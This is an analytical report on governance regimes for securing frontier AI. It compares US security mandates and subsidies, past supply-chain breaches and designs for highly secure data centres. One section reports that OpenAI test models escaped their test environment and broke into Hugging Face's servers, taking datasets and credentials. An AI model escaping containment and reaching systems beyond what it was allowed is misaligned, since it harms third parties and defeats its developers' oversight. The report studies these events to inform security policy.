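The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares US regimes that get private organisations to meet security standards. It counts seven regimes but lists eight cases.

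| What the regime protects | Who runs it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Every plant operator |
| Chemical sites (until 2023) | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Sites with large enough stocks of dangerous chemicals |
| The electricity grid | An industry body, NERC, and a federal regulator, FERC | Companies that generate and transmit bulk power |
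| Health records (HIPAA) | Department of Health and Human Services | Over a million care providers, insurers and related organisations |
| Payment card data | An industry council | Merchants, banks and payment processors |
| Classified information | A Defense Department agency | Contractors that take on classified work |
| Other sensitive defence information | Defense Department | Defence contractors that hold it |
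| Federal data in the cloud (FedRAMP) | General Services Administration | Cloud providers that sell to federal agencies |

Mitch and colleagues chose these cases for their variety rather than their success. Some are mandatory and others voluntary, and they protect very different things. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on the covered organisations' security to say which approach protects best, so they mostly compared whether organisations followed the rules.

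The reasons for creating the regimes largely match the models. In electricity and payment cards, one careless company could harm the rest, and both industries set up their own regimes before any government did. This fits the two-firm game at $260 million, where each firm gains from a rule that also binds the other. In nuclear power and chemicals, most of the harm from an attack would fall on the public, and the government took charge. The other regimes protect patients' records or the government's own information.

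Mitch and colleagues found that compliance suffers when any of four elements is weak. The first is the capacity of the body in charge, meaning its legal powers, staff and expertise. The number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose substantially. At one point there were only 60 investigators, with at least 16,000 organisations for each. FedRAMP approved cloud providers so slowly that some federal agencies used unapproved services. A regime for AI would cover far fewer firms, so finding inspectors who understand the systems would probably be harder than finding enough of them.

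Clear requirements are the second element. A prescriptive rule tells a firm exactly what to do, which makes it easier to follow and enforce, but firms may treat it as a list of boxes to tick. A flexible rule states the result and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. Mitch and colleagues describe a university building that holds dangerous chemicals, where controlling who enters the building would make more sense than fencing the open campus. But someone then has to judge whether each firm's plan is good enough. Flexible rules also demand more of firms. Small health care providers, for example, had trouble completing the risk assessments that HIPAA requires.

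The clearest failures were in the third element, verification. The Defense Department at first let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors checked a sample and found missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and poor protection of sensitive information. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win work. Similarly, when the health department stopped relying on self-assessment and began auditing a sample of organisations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Outside checks can also fail. Some of the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

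The fourth element is enforcement. A regulator can fine a firm, publicise its failures, or take away a licence or contract. Most regulators use these powers sparingly and give firms time to fix a problem first. The strength of the threat depends on what the firm would lose. A nuclear plant cannot operate without its licence, whereas a contractor that finds the rules for classified work too burdensome can give up the work. A developer that earns little from the government could also give up its government work.

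Strict rules also favour large firms. Many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, told researchers and officials that the rules on classified information and defence contractors' cybersecurity were a significant barrier to government work. The government has responded with free counselling and training, a small subsidy to help firms meet the procurement conditions.

### Electricity: 40 years from advice to law

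In 1965, a power failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. The government's investigation recommended voluntary reliability measures, which led the industry to create what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Utilities rely on each other for power when demand is high, so a utility that neglects its equipment or security can cause problems for the others.

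NERC could not force companies to follow its standards, and some did not fully follow them. It asked Congress for the power to enforce them. In 2003 the grid suffered its largest blackout, and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 made the standards enforceable and allowed NERC to penalise companies that broke them. NERC's members still develop the standards, and FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, approves them and makes them binding. Ten of the standards now cover the protection of critical infrastructure from cyber and physical attacks.

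The law fixed the gap in authority, since companies can no longer choose which standards to follow. It is less clear how much safer the law made the grid. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2019 that the standards did not fully cover the cybersecurity practices recommended by a leading standards body. Mitch and colleagues cite this as an example of how standards can be weaker when an industry writes them. The companies know their equipment best, but they also have to pay to meet the standards they write.

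The electricity industry also had evidence that AI firms lack, because millions of people noticed the blackouts and investigators could trace the causes. Both blackouts were accidents, but they led to the body and the law that now deal with attacks too. If a spy agency secretly copied a model's weights, there might be no public event to persuade legislators that voluntary standards had failed.

### Chemical sites: a duty that expired

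Congress first authorised the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2006, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. The programme was meant to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or sabotaging the sites that held them. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of such sites, so the owners would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster.

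Sites had to report their stocks of certain chemicals. If officials judged a site high-risk, the owner had to assess its weaknesses and write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft and controlling access. Officials reviewed the plan, worked with the owner to adapt it to the site, and inspected the result. They could accept alternative measures that achieved the same outcome. Owners paid for the protection, but the government gave them free guidance and training.

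This flexibility suited an industry in which sites differ greatly, but the guidance became outdated. A GAO review in 2020 found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and some owners said it was no longer relevant to them. Attackers' methods change much faster than that, so a similar regime for AI data centres would need a budget for rewriting its guidance as well as for inspections.

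The programme ended because Congress did not renew it. The House of Representatives voted 409–1 for a two-year extension, but a senator blocked debate on the bill on July 26, 2023 (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023). The programme's legal authority expired two days later. The government announced that about 3,300 high-risk sites were no longer bound by the rules (reproduced in Chemical Facility Security News, *CFATS Expiration Notice*, 2023).

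According to CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*, the agency can no longer inspect sites, make them report their chemicals or require them to carry out their security plans. It can only encourage them to maintain their protection and offer voluntary help. A month after the programme lapsed, the Press Herald reported on officials' fears and noted that the sites had also vetted prospective employees for links to terrorism. In 2025, Mitch and colleagues described the programme as still unenforceable.

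Some of the protection presumably remains, since a site has little reason to remove a fence. Checks on new employees are easier to drop because each one costs money. But nobody can measure how much protection remains, because the inspections ended on the same day as the duty. The government's list of dangerous sites is also going out of date, since companies no longer have to report new plants.

Some of the regulated companies were unhappy that the rules ended. The National Association of Chemical Distributors complained that the lapse left sites to face national security threats "on their own". Companies that have already paid for protection may want their competitors to pay for it too, and when the rules end they lose the government's advice as well as its inspections.

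### Cockpit doors: a deadline and a grant

The hijackers of September 11, 2001 got into the cockpits of four airliners. That November, Congress passed a law to strengthen cockpit doors, and in January 2002 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued detailed standards. The new doors had to resist forced entry and gunfire, and airlines had until April 9, 2003 to install them. Congress provided at least $100 million toward the airlines' costs.

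The deadline was less than 17 months after the law. The rule suited a tight deadline because each type of aircraft needed one approved design, which mechanics could fit to every plane of that type. The FAA had a way to check the design because it has to approve such changes to an airliner. An inspector can easily see whether a plane has the door.

The cockpit door has to open during flight, however, so in 2018 Congress ordered a second barrier on newly built airliners to protect the cockpit while the door is open. The door also protects an attacker who is already inside the cockpit. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. An AI developer that encrypts its model weights has a similar problem if one employee holds all the keys.

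### Huawei and ZTE equipment: a bill larger than the budget

The United States passed the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 to remove telecoms equipment that it considered a security risk, mostly made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Under a programme that the industry calls "rip and replace", the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would reimburse smaller carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of the equipment. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) is the most recent full account of the programme.

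Congress appropriated $1.9 billion for the programme in 2020. The carriers then applied with estimates of their costs, and the FCC approved a total of $4.98 billion, of which the appropriation covered only about 38%. Congress did not authorise the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024. The FCC borrowed that sum from the Treasury in March 2025 and soon had enough to cover all approved costs for carriers with two million customers or fewer. One larger applicant, Level 3, received what was left, which was about 30% of its estimate.

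The smaller carriers then had until May 8, 2026 to finish, while Level 3 has until May 27, 2027. By mid-June 2026, the smaller carriers had certified that they had removed all the risky equipment in 53 of their 126 projects, or 42%. In December 2025, 13 projects had been complete, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The full funding and the deadline probably both contributed to this increase, though some carriers may have delayed the paperwork until it was due.

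By the end of May 2026, the FCC had approved payments of about $1.49 billion. This was less than the first appropriation, but it does not show that that amount was enough. While the first appropriation had to cover every carrier, each could count on money for only part of its costs, and a small company takes a serious risk by starting to replace a network without knowing whether it can afford to finish. For several years, carriers named the shortage of money as one of the main obstacles.

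More money did not solve the carriers' other problems. In the most recent progress reports, about 35% of carriers described trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. About 15% mentioned a shortage of workers, 15% the weather, and 11% delays with permits or site access. Some also said that prices had risen since they wrote their estimates. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) reported that the FCC gave 26 companies more time. A later FCC notice (2026) reminded carriers that they must keep filing progress reports until they certified that the work was finished.

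The FCC checked the spending closely. Carriers had to report their progress every 90 days and their spending twice a year. The FCC and an accounting firm compared invoices with a catalogue of expected prices. They had received 57,743 claims by the end of May. The FCC deemed less than 0.1% of payments improper. It also audits carriers and inspects their sites. When one company refused to let inspectors into two of its premises, the FCC proposed a fine of $14,000. That is a small amount for a network operator, but a carrier that breaks the rules and does not correct the violation must also repay everything it received.

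These checks are good evidence that the money paid for the intended work. They don't show how much safer the networks became, because the replacement equipment can have its own flaws. The programme also removed a known risk from a fixed list of networks, which is a much narrower task than protecting those networks from every capable attacker.

### Cyber grants to states and local governments

An infrastructure law passed in November 2021 authorised $1 billion over four years to improve the cybersecurity of state and local governments. GAO's *DHS Implemented a Grant Program*, published in April 2025, describes how the Department of Homeland Security spent the first part of the $1 billion. Each state received at least 1% of the money and had to pass at least 80% of its grant to local governments. Recipients contributed 10% of the cost in the first year and 20% in the second.

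Congress had authorised $600 million for the first two years, but by August 2024 the department had provided only about $172 million, to 33 states and territories. That money funded 839 projects, at an average of about $205,000 each.

| Type of project | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| New equipment | 187 | $22 million |
| Risk assessments | 94 | $20 million |
| Training | 69 | $15 million |
| Monitoring for intruders | 43 | $22 million |
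| Multifactor authentication and other login security | 43 | $4 million |
| Several of these or other types combined | 333 | $75 million |

The remaining 70 projects were mostly for policy work and for hiring contractors. Most of the projects in the table need ongoing work, because software subscriptions expire, new employees need training, and somebody has to respond to monitoring alarms. Recipients had four years to complete their work, so none of the grants had reached its final report when GAO examined them.

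Officials mainly verified plans, using a checklist to confirm that each state's cybersecurity plan contained 16 required elements. They also collected reports on progress and spending, and states had to complete an anonymous yearly self-assessment of their security. GAO concluded that the department had followed the law in reviewing applications, but did not test whether anyone's systems had become harder to break into. Self-assessment often hides serious gaps, as Mitch and colleagues found in other regimes.

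Tennessee's chief information officer told Congress that the programme had helped her state secure nearly 90,000 devices on local networks, according to MeriTalk's *State Tech Officials Urge Congress To Renew Cybersecurity Grants*. She added that many local governments could not have afforded this on their own. If she is right, the grants had high additionality, and additionality could well be higher for small towns than for rich AI companies. But she was asking for more money, and nobody has compared towns that received grants with similar towns that did not.

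The way the money was divided among states probably made it less effective. Each state received a guaranteed minimum, so the grants did not go only where the risk was greatest. The law required CISA to study a risk-based formula by September 2024, but the agency missed the deadline.

The programme's authority lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026 without any money for new grants (StateTech, *Congress Revives State and Local Cyber Grants*, 2025). Sources disagree about whether Congress renewed it after that. In March 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Cyber Grants for States Are Authorized but Unfunded, Officials Say* (2026) described a renewal without new funding, and in May, Nextgov's *State leaders renew call for cyber grant program’s renewal* (2026) said the programme would expire in September 2026. But Quinlan (2026), in *Restoring State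 and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*, wrote that it had expired in September 2025 and that Congress had yet to renew it. In the summer of 2026, supporters were still asking for $300 million to restart the grants for a year.

State officials had warned GAO that projects would be hard to sustain after the grants ended, although some planned to use state, local or other federal money. Quinlan reports that the federal government has also cut part of its funding for an organisation that gave free monitoring and other help to 18,000 public bodies and infrastructure operators. The organisation also ran the yearly self-assessment. A town could therefore lose its grant and its free monitoring at about the same time.

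New York has since both required security and helped pay for it. In March 2026, it became the first state to set detailed minimum cybersecurity rules for water systems, and it offers them technical help and a dedicated grant fund. The rules are too new to have shown results, but while they remain in force, water systems will have to comply even if the grants run out.

### Which AI security measures resemble which case

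The cases differ in several ways that would also matter for AI firms.

| Case | One-off or recurring | Could inspectors check it? | Were the costs known in advance? | Who owned the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity standards | Recurring | Partly, with repeated checks | Varied by company | Power companies |
| Chemical sites | Both | Fences easily, staff vetting less so | Estimated, but varied by site | Site owners |
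| Cockpit doors | One-off, plus upkeep | Easily | Fairly well | Airlines |
| Telecoms replacement | One-off | Yes, but at many sites | Estimated, but prices rose | Carriers |
| Cyber grants | Mostly recurring | With difficulty | The budget was, the need was not | State and local governments |

Some protections for AI data centres resemble cockpit doors in that an inspector can see and test them, and the owner pays for them mainly once. Examples include locked cages around servers, rooms that block radio signals, and a device that limits how much data can leave the building. A mandate with a deadline and a contribution toward the cost could work well for these, especially if many sites can use the same design. But there are far fewer large AI data centres than the thousands of nearly identical airliners, and they often differ from each other, so each site may need its own design. That would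 make the work slower and its cost harder to predict.

Replacing flawed accelerators or untrusted parts in existing data centres would be more like the telecoms programme. The government could list the affected equipment, count it and confirm its removal. It could also easily underestimate the cost, because every provider would want replacements at once and the supply of advanced chips is concentrated in a few factories. The telecoms programme suggests that the government should collect cost estimates before it fixes a budget, and then fund each project in full. If money is short, finishing the work at the most dangerous sites first would probably achieve more than giving every site a fraction of what it needs.

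Staff vetting, monitoring for intruders and regular attack tests resemble most of the work under the cyber grants. They cost money every year, and one inspection reveals little about how well people do them. A grant for one or two years could pay for monitoring software but leave nobody to watch it. A government that wants these measures to last could require them by law, as New York has done for water systems, or keep paying for them.

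The electricity case is the closest match for rules that have to cover every company holding a copy of the same weights, or every provider using the same firmware. A standard has to apply to all of these companies because they depend on each other, and it has to change over time because new flaws keep appearing. A body like NERC could let the firms draft the standards while a public regulator approves them. The regulator would still have to ask for stronger protection than the firms would choose for themselves, because a theft could also harm people outside the industry.

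The chemical programme is a useful model for rules that set a required result, such as stopping the kind of attacker used to define SL4, and let each site propose how to achieve it. Such rules would suit developers whose buildings and systems differ, but they require inspectors who can judge the plans. If the legal authority for the rules has to be renewed every few years, a firm may hesitate to pay for protection that its competitors could soon be free to drop.

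In all five cases, the organisation that received or installed the protection owned it afterward. Ownership matters more for telecoms equipment, which a carrier also uses to serve its customers, than for a cockpit door, which has little value to an airline apart from security. A carrier could try to use public money to buy a better network than it had before, so the FCC compares the new equipment's capabilities with the old equipment's and considers what alternatives would cost. The temptation would be much stronger with AI accelerators, because a newer chip can be both more secure and much faster. If the government paid the full price of replacing a cloud provider's old chips, much of the money could go toward computing power that the provider would otherwise have bought itself.

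## Incidents in which one company's weakness reached another

The models assume that weak security at one company can harm another. Several incidents show that this happens to AI companies and their suppliers. In some of these incidents, though, the victim could have stopped the attack on its own, and some of the best-documented thefts of AI technology involved no second company.

### A chip factory and a cloud provider

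On the evening of August 3, 2018, a virus began to spread through the factories of TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips. Staff had made a mistake while installing software on a new manufacturing tool, and the virus entered the company's network when they connected the tool to it. Two days later, TSMC had recovered about 80% of the affected tools (TSMC, 2018). It initially estimated that the outbreak would reduce that quarter's revenue by about 3% and its gross margin by one percentage point, and later lowered the revenue figure to 2%. It also said that the virus had not compromised confidential information.

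The incident was the first time a virus had brought down a TSMC facility, according to Fortune (2018), which named Apple and Qualcomm among the companies that depend on such suppliers. Customers had to wait for chips, which TSMC expected to deliver the next quarter, but there is no sign that the virus spread to their systems. The incident is weak evidence that chip makers spend too little on security, because TSMC itself lost a lot of money and so had a strong reason to prevent a repeat. By contrast, a hidden flaw in a chip's firmware would leave the factory running, and most of the loss would fall on customers.

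The 2023 attack on Microsoft's cloud email did far more harm to customers. A hacking group with ties to the Chinese government had a signing key that let it forge proof that it had logged in as somebody else. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a second flaw let the group use it on business and government accounts too.

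The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the official US investigation, lists 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts among the victims. The US Commerce Secretary was also a victim, and the intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the attack. It could do so because it paid for a premium licence that included a log of who had opened which mailbox, and its staff had written their own alert for suspicious entries. Customers without the premium licence could not see that log. The State Department's spending therefore protected 21 other organisations that had not contributed to it. The Board recommended that cloud providers include basic logs at no extra charge.

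The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". Microsoft's business system replaced old keys automatically, but staff replaced them by hand in its older consumer system. In 2021, after that manual process caused a major outage, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys. The Board found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, so better protection was evidently affordable. This is the clearest case in this section of a supplier that spent too little on security while its customers suffered much of the damage.

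The attackers took emails rather than model weights, but a developer that rents servers relies on its provider's login systems much as the email customers did. Almost as soon as Microsoft disabled the key, the attackers began sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes.

### Shared code and a shared vendor

In the spring of 2026, three attacks on open-source software reached AI companies. In the first, a group called TeamPCP hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected login credentials and affected thousands of companies, even though the library's defenders removed it within hours.

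One of them was Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that an extortion gang then claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. The weakness in the library may therefore have exposed Mercor and, through Mercor, the developers.

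The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. A class action affecting more than 40,000 people followed. According to Nolan, reports that the thieves took customer datasets and project details from the developers are unconfirmed.

On March 31, attackers tampered with Axios, a programming library, and OpenAI's system for signing its Mac apps downloaded the malicious version. Macs use the signature to verify that an app comes from OpenAI, so anyone who stole the signing certificate could have passed off a fake app as ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not taken the certificate but replaced it anyway, so Mac users had to update their apps. In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), OpenAI blamed its own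 settings, which accepted new versions of outside code automatically instead of keeping to a known version or waiting to see whether a new one was safe.

Within six weeks, malicious code in another library, TanStack, infected two OpenAI employees' computers, and the attackers took some credentials from the company's internal code. After the Axios attack, OpenAI had started to install controls that would have blocked the download, but those two computers did not have them yet, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Mac users had to update a second time. OpenAI found no evidence that either attack had reached customer data or compromised its intellectual property.

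OpenAI's admission that it could have blocked both attacks is believable, because a company has little reason to invent its own mistakes. It has more reason to play down what it lost, although it hired outside investigators both times.

OpenAI sped up its work on these controls after the first attack, as the models predict for protection that also covers attacks through other firms. But one of the controls, a waiting period before installing new code, works only if somebody else finds the problem first, so a company that waits free rides on the people who check new releases. If everybody waited without checking, malicious code would probably go undetected for longer.

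### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into some of its servers and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible, but five days later OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack.

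OpenAI had been testing models internally, some without the usual safety filters. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes OpenAI's first account, in which the models escaped from the test environment and picked Hugging Face as a likely source of answers to the test. OpenAI said the break-in involved stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face said it began with a malicious dataset that made its servers run code.

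The agents accessed some internal datasets and service credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models. Altered models could have spread the damage to anyone who downloaded them.

Both companies had weaknesses. Hugging Face has since closed the flaw in how it processed datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The behaviour had first appeared more than two months earlier, and OpenAI considered it as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends) as of security, according to CyberScoop's article *OpenAI*. RAND's security levels are meant to stop attackers from getting at a model. A subsidy or mandate based on them might have done little here, because the developer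 needed to stop its own model from getting out.

Hugging Face also depended on other companies for its recovery. It tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face instead ran a model with published weights on its own servers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without those filters.

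Hugging Face has not said how much the attack cost it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power. Jacobs (2026) explains in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that the computing power was for developers and researchers to build new security tools. The $100 million is therefore not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by July 27, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. In September, a lawsuit argued that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct and asked a court to stop them from hacking again. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

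### Thefts that needed no second company

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that he took hundreds of confidential documents on AI chip technology to build a start-up in China. The documents covered Google's own accelerators, its GPU systems and a network card for AI supercomputers, according to ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage*.

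The Ding case is evidence of espionage against the chip layer, but not of interdependence between companies. Ding was an insider who abused his access, so better security at Google's suppliers or customers would not have stopped him. The commercial loss also fell largely on Google, which already had a strong reason to prevent it.

Much of what the public knows about Chinese efforts to acquire AI technology also involves methods that don't require a break-in at a neighbouring firm. Andrew Lohn, a security researcher at Georgetown University, described those efforts to a congressional commission in April. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn 2026) lists several such methods: recruiting or coercing researchers, smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, and using American models' answers to train Chinese ones. None of Lohn's examples is a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights.

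Lohn expects the danger to grow. He describes many AI developers as relative newcomers with little experience of sophisticated espionage. Until recently, China had limited reasons to steal from them, but leading models now help find flaws in software. Anthropic had not made its Mythos model publicly available when he testified, so he argued that China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. AI developers also hold lists of thousands of newly found flaws. If a spy stole such a list before the flaws were fixed, much of the harm would fall on the software's users rather than on the AI developer.

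Lohn also gives reasons for doubt. China blocks American AI services and had not bought any of the chips that the United States had recently allowed it to import. A Chinese attacker had used Anthropic's models against real victims, but with familiar techniques. Lohn considered a large AI boost to China's hacking "more hypothetical than realized". The Hugging Face attack three months later showed that AI agents can break into a company's systems largely by themselves, though it is not evidence about China.

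### Who paid, and who could have prevented the harm

The table leaves out the Google theft, which did not pass between companies, and divides the LiteLLM attack into its two steps.

| Incident | Direction | Where the weakness was | Who was harmed | Known cost | Could the harmed company have prevented it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus at TSMC | Upstream to downstream | TSMC | TSMC, and customers waiting for chips | About 2% of TSMC's quarterly revenue, by its later estimate; customers' cost unknown | Customers could not, except by keeping spare chips |
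| Microsoft email | Upstream to downstream | Microsoft | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | Unknown | No |
| LiteLLM to Mercor | Upstream to downstream | The library, and perhaps Mercor | Mercor and its contractors | Unknown | Probably, by waiting before installing new code |
| Mercor to developers | Upstream to downstream | Mercor | Possibly OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | Unknown | Only by sharing less with Mercor |
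| Axios library | Upstream to downstream | The library and OpenAI | OpenAI, and Mac users who had to update | Unknown | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
| TanStack library | Upstream to downstream | The library and OpenAI | OpenAI, and Mac users who had to update | Unknown | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
| Hugging Face | Sideways | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Unknown | Perhaps, by fixing its own flaw |

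In six of the seven cases, the weakness passed from supplier to customer, as expected in a supply chain. None clearly passed from customer to supplier. The Hugging Face case comes closest, because the agents attacked a platform by giving it a dataset, as an ordinary user might.

The victim could clearly have protected itself in two cases and might have done so in two more. In those four, the attack arrived as code or data that the victim's computers ran, so the victim had a chance to check it first. In the other three, the supplier made the product, ran the service or held the data, and the victim's defences could do little. Public money or rules aimed at developers could therefore help with infected libraries, but the cloud provider has to fix a failure like Microsoft's.

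There is no public record that the company at fault in any of these cases compensated another company for its losses. Weak security did hurt TSMC, which lost revenue, and Mercor, which lost work from Meta. But OpenAI dealt with the infected libraries at its own expense, Hugging Face rebuilt its own servers, and the State Department had paid extra for the log that exposed Microsoft's failure.

### What the public record leaves out

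Seven cases are too few to show how often one company's weakness harms another, and they include only incidents that somebody noticed. Malicious code in a popular library affects thousands of companies, and security researchers soon find it, but a spy who copies one model may leave no trace. The list therefore probably underrepresents targeted thefts relative to mass attacks. Nobody has published a confirmed rate for the theft of model weights, and the absence of a confirmed case does not mean the rate is zero.

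Prosecutions are an even poorer guide. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the US Justice Department described Ding's conviction as the first successful prosecution related to AI theft by China. If prosecutors need years to win one case against an employee who worked in the United States, they will catch few foreign hackers.

Companies also have reasons to stay silent about breaches. Mercor faced a lawsuit and lost work within days of confirming its breach. In 2009, hackers attacked Google and more than two dozen other companies in a campaign called Operation Aurora. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that only Google confirmed it was a victim.

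Lohn suggests that CISA may be able to require AI developers to report breaches. Such reports would give researchers more cases to count, but they would not always show who was at fault. For example, Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got its key, and still did not know nine months after the breach was discovered.

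## Engineering estimates of what stronger security costs

Protecting an AI model from the most capable states (SL5) would take a purpose-built data centre and probably new security features in the accelerators. Engineers published designs for much of this in 2026 but priced very little of it. The designs still help in judging subsidies and mandates, because they show which measures a firm could buy on its own.

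### A site that only runs finished models

One way to protect a model is to build a data centre without most of the usual functions. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes planning a site this way to withstand a state attacker. Comer and Young started with the losses the owner could not accept, whereas many security plans start with a list of threats and add a control for each. They then listed every step in the site's work, cut the steps and features it could do without, set rules for whatever remained, and repeated the process.

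The resulting site tolerates delays and interruptions. It has fixed software, no networking, few physical deliveries and few people inside. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". If they are right, a government that pays for extra controls at existing sites may never bring those sites up to SL5.

RAND's August 2026 design makes similar choices for data centres that only do inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. It divides the site into strictly separated partitions, so that breaking into one does not give an attacker access to the rest. It also uses data diodes, which are links that can physically carry data in only one direction, such as an optical cable with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. An intruder cannot send anything back through the link, whatever software they control.

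But the site has to receive questions and send answers, so data must flow both ways, and a diode on the outbound path does not stop weights from leaving. Security therefore depends heavily on the rules for passing data between partitions. RAND wants engineers to verify these rules formally, which means proving mathematically that they work as specified, though a proof covers only what is in the specification. Such proofs are practical for small components and very hard for large ones, so each feature left out makes verification easier.

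RAND argues that all of this is possible today, but the restrictions make the sites unsuitable for general use. A model inside one presumably could not browse the web, and its developer could not change the software every day. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The developer would also have to train the model elsewhere first, and a thief could copy it there.

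### A site where researchers can still work

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) presents a second design, which also covers training and research. It is a first draft written for the SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare.

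The research network has no connection to outside networks. Within it, areas called weight enclaves hold the most sensitive models and run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers and AI models doing research can run unreviewed code elsewhere on the network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabit per second. A thief who used the whole connection would need about six months to copy them, while the same limit would allow about 20,000 words of text to leave every second, which is plenty for a research team. But a public service that sent ten words a second to each of 100,000 users would need a limit 50 times higher, and a thief could then copy the weights in less than four days. The method works best for a developer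 that mainly uses its strongest model for its own research, which is the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind.

Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and any transfer above the limit has to be made on encrypted physical media. This may rule out training one model across several data centres, which developers do to get around power and cooling constraints at a single site.

A limit on outgoing data gives algorithmic secrets much less protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that these secrets are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. To protect them as well, a developer would have to apply strict controls to far more of its offices and staff.

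The buildings follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, with interlocking double doors at every entrance and no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding blocks radio signals, because an attacker can learn a lot from a working computer's emissions. The server racks that process the most sensitive models have their own shielding, which reduces the power of escaping signals by a factor of ten billion. Every pipe and cable must pass through the barrier without weakening it, so builders need to plan these crossings before construction.

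The accelerators need new features too. In an ordinary server, the main processor can read much of what an accelerator holds, so an attacker who controls the server may get the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator itself to block that access, encrypt its traffic with other accelerators, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. They find that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still rely on a protected area of the main processor for some of these protections, and that commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks. Such features take years to develop, and a chip maker has to include them before it sends a design to the factory, so a developer that asks for them when it orders finished chips is too late for that generation.

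The draft divides jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the top level may enter the protected zones without an escort, and always in pairs. Keeping two people in a zone around the clock requires at least nine staff working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and illness. The company checks these staff through interviews, references and a long disclosure form modelled on the government's, and repeats the checks every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a top intelligence service, and some US states also restrict how closely employers may monitor staff.

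The draft leaves other technical problems open. Outside training data may contain hidden attacks, and nobody can reliably detect the most sophisticated ones. It is also unclear whether encrypted links between distant sites could withstand attacks by a leading state. A law that mandated SL5 today would have to be vague on these points or require something nobody knows how to build.

### What NIST finds missing in today's data centres

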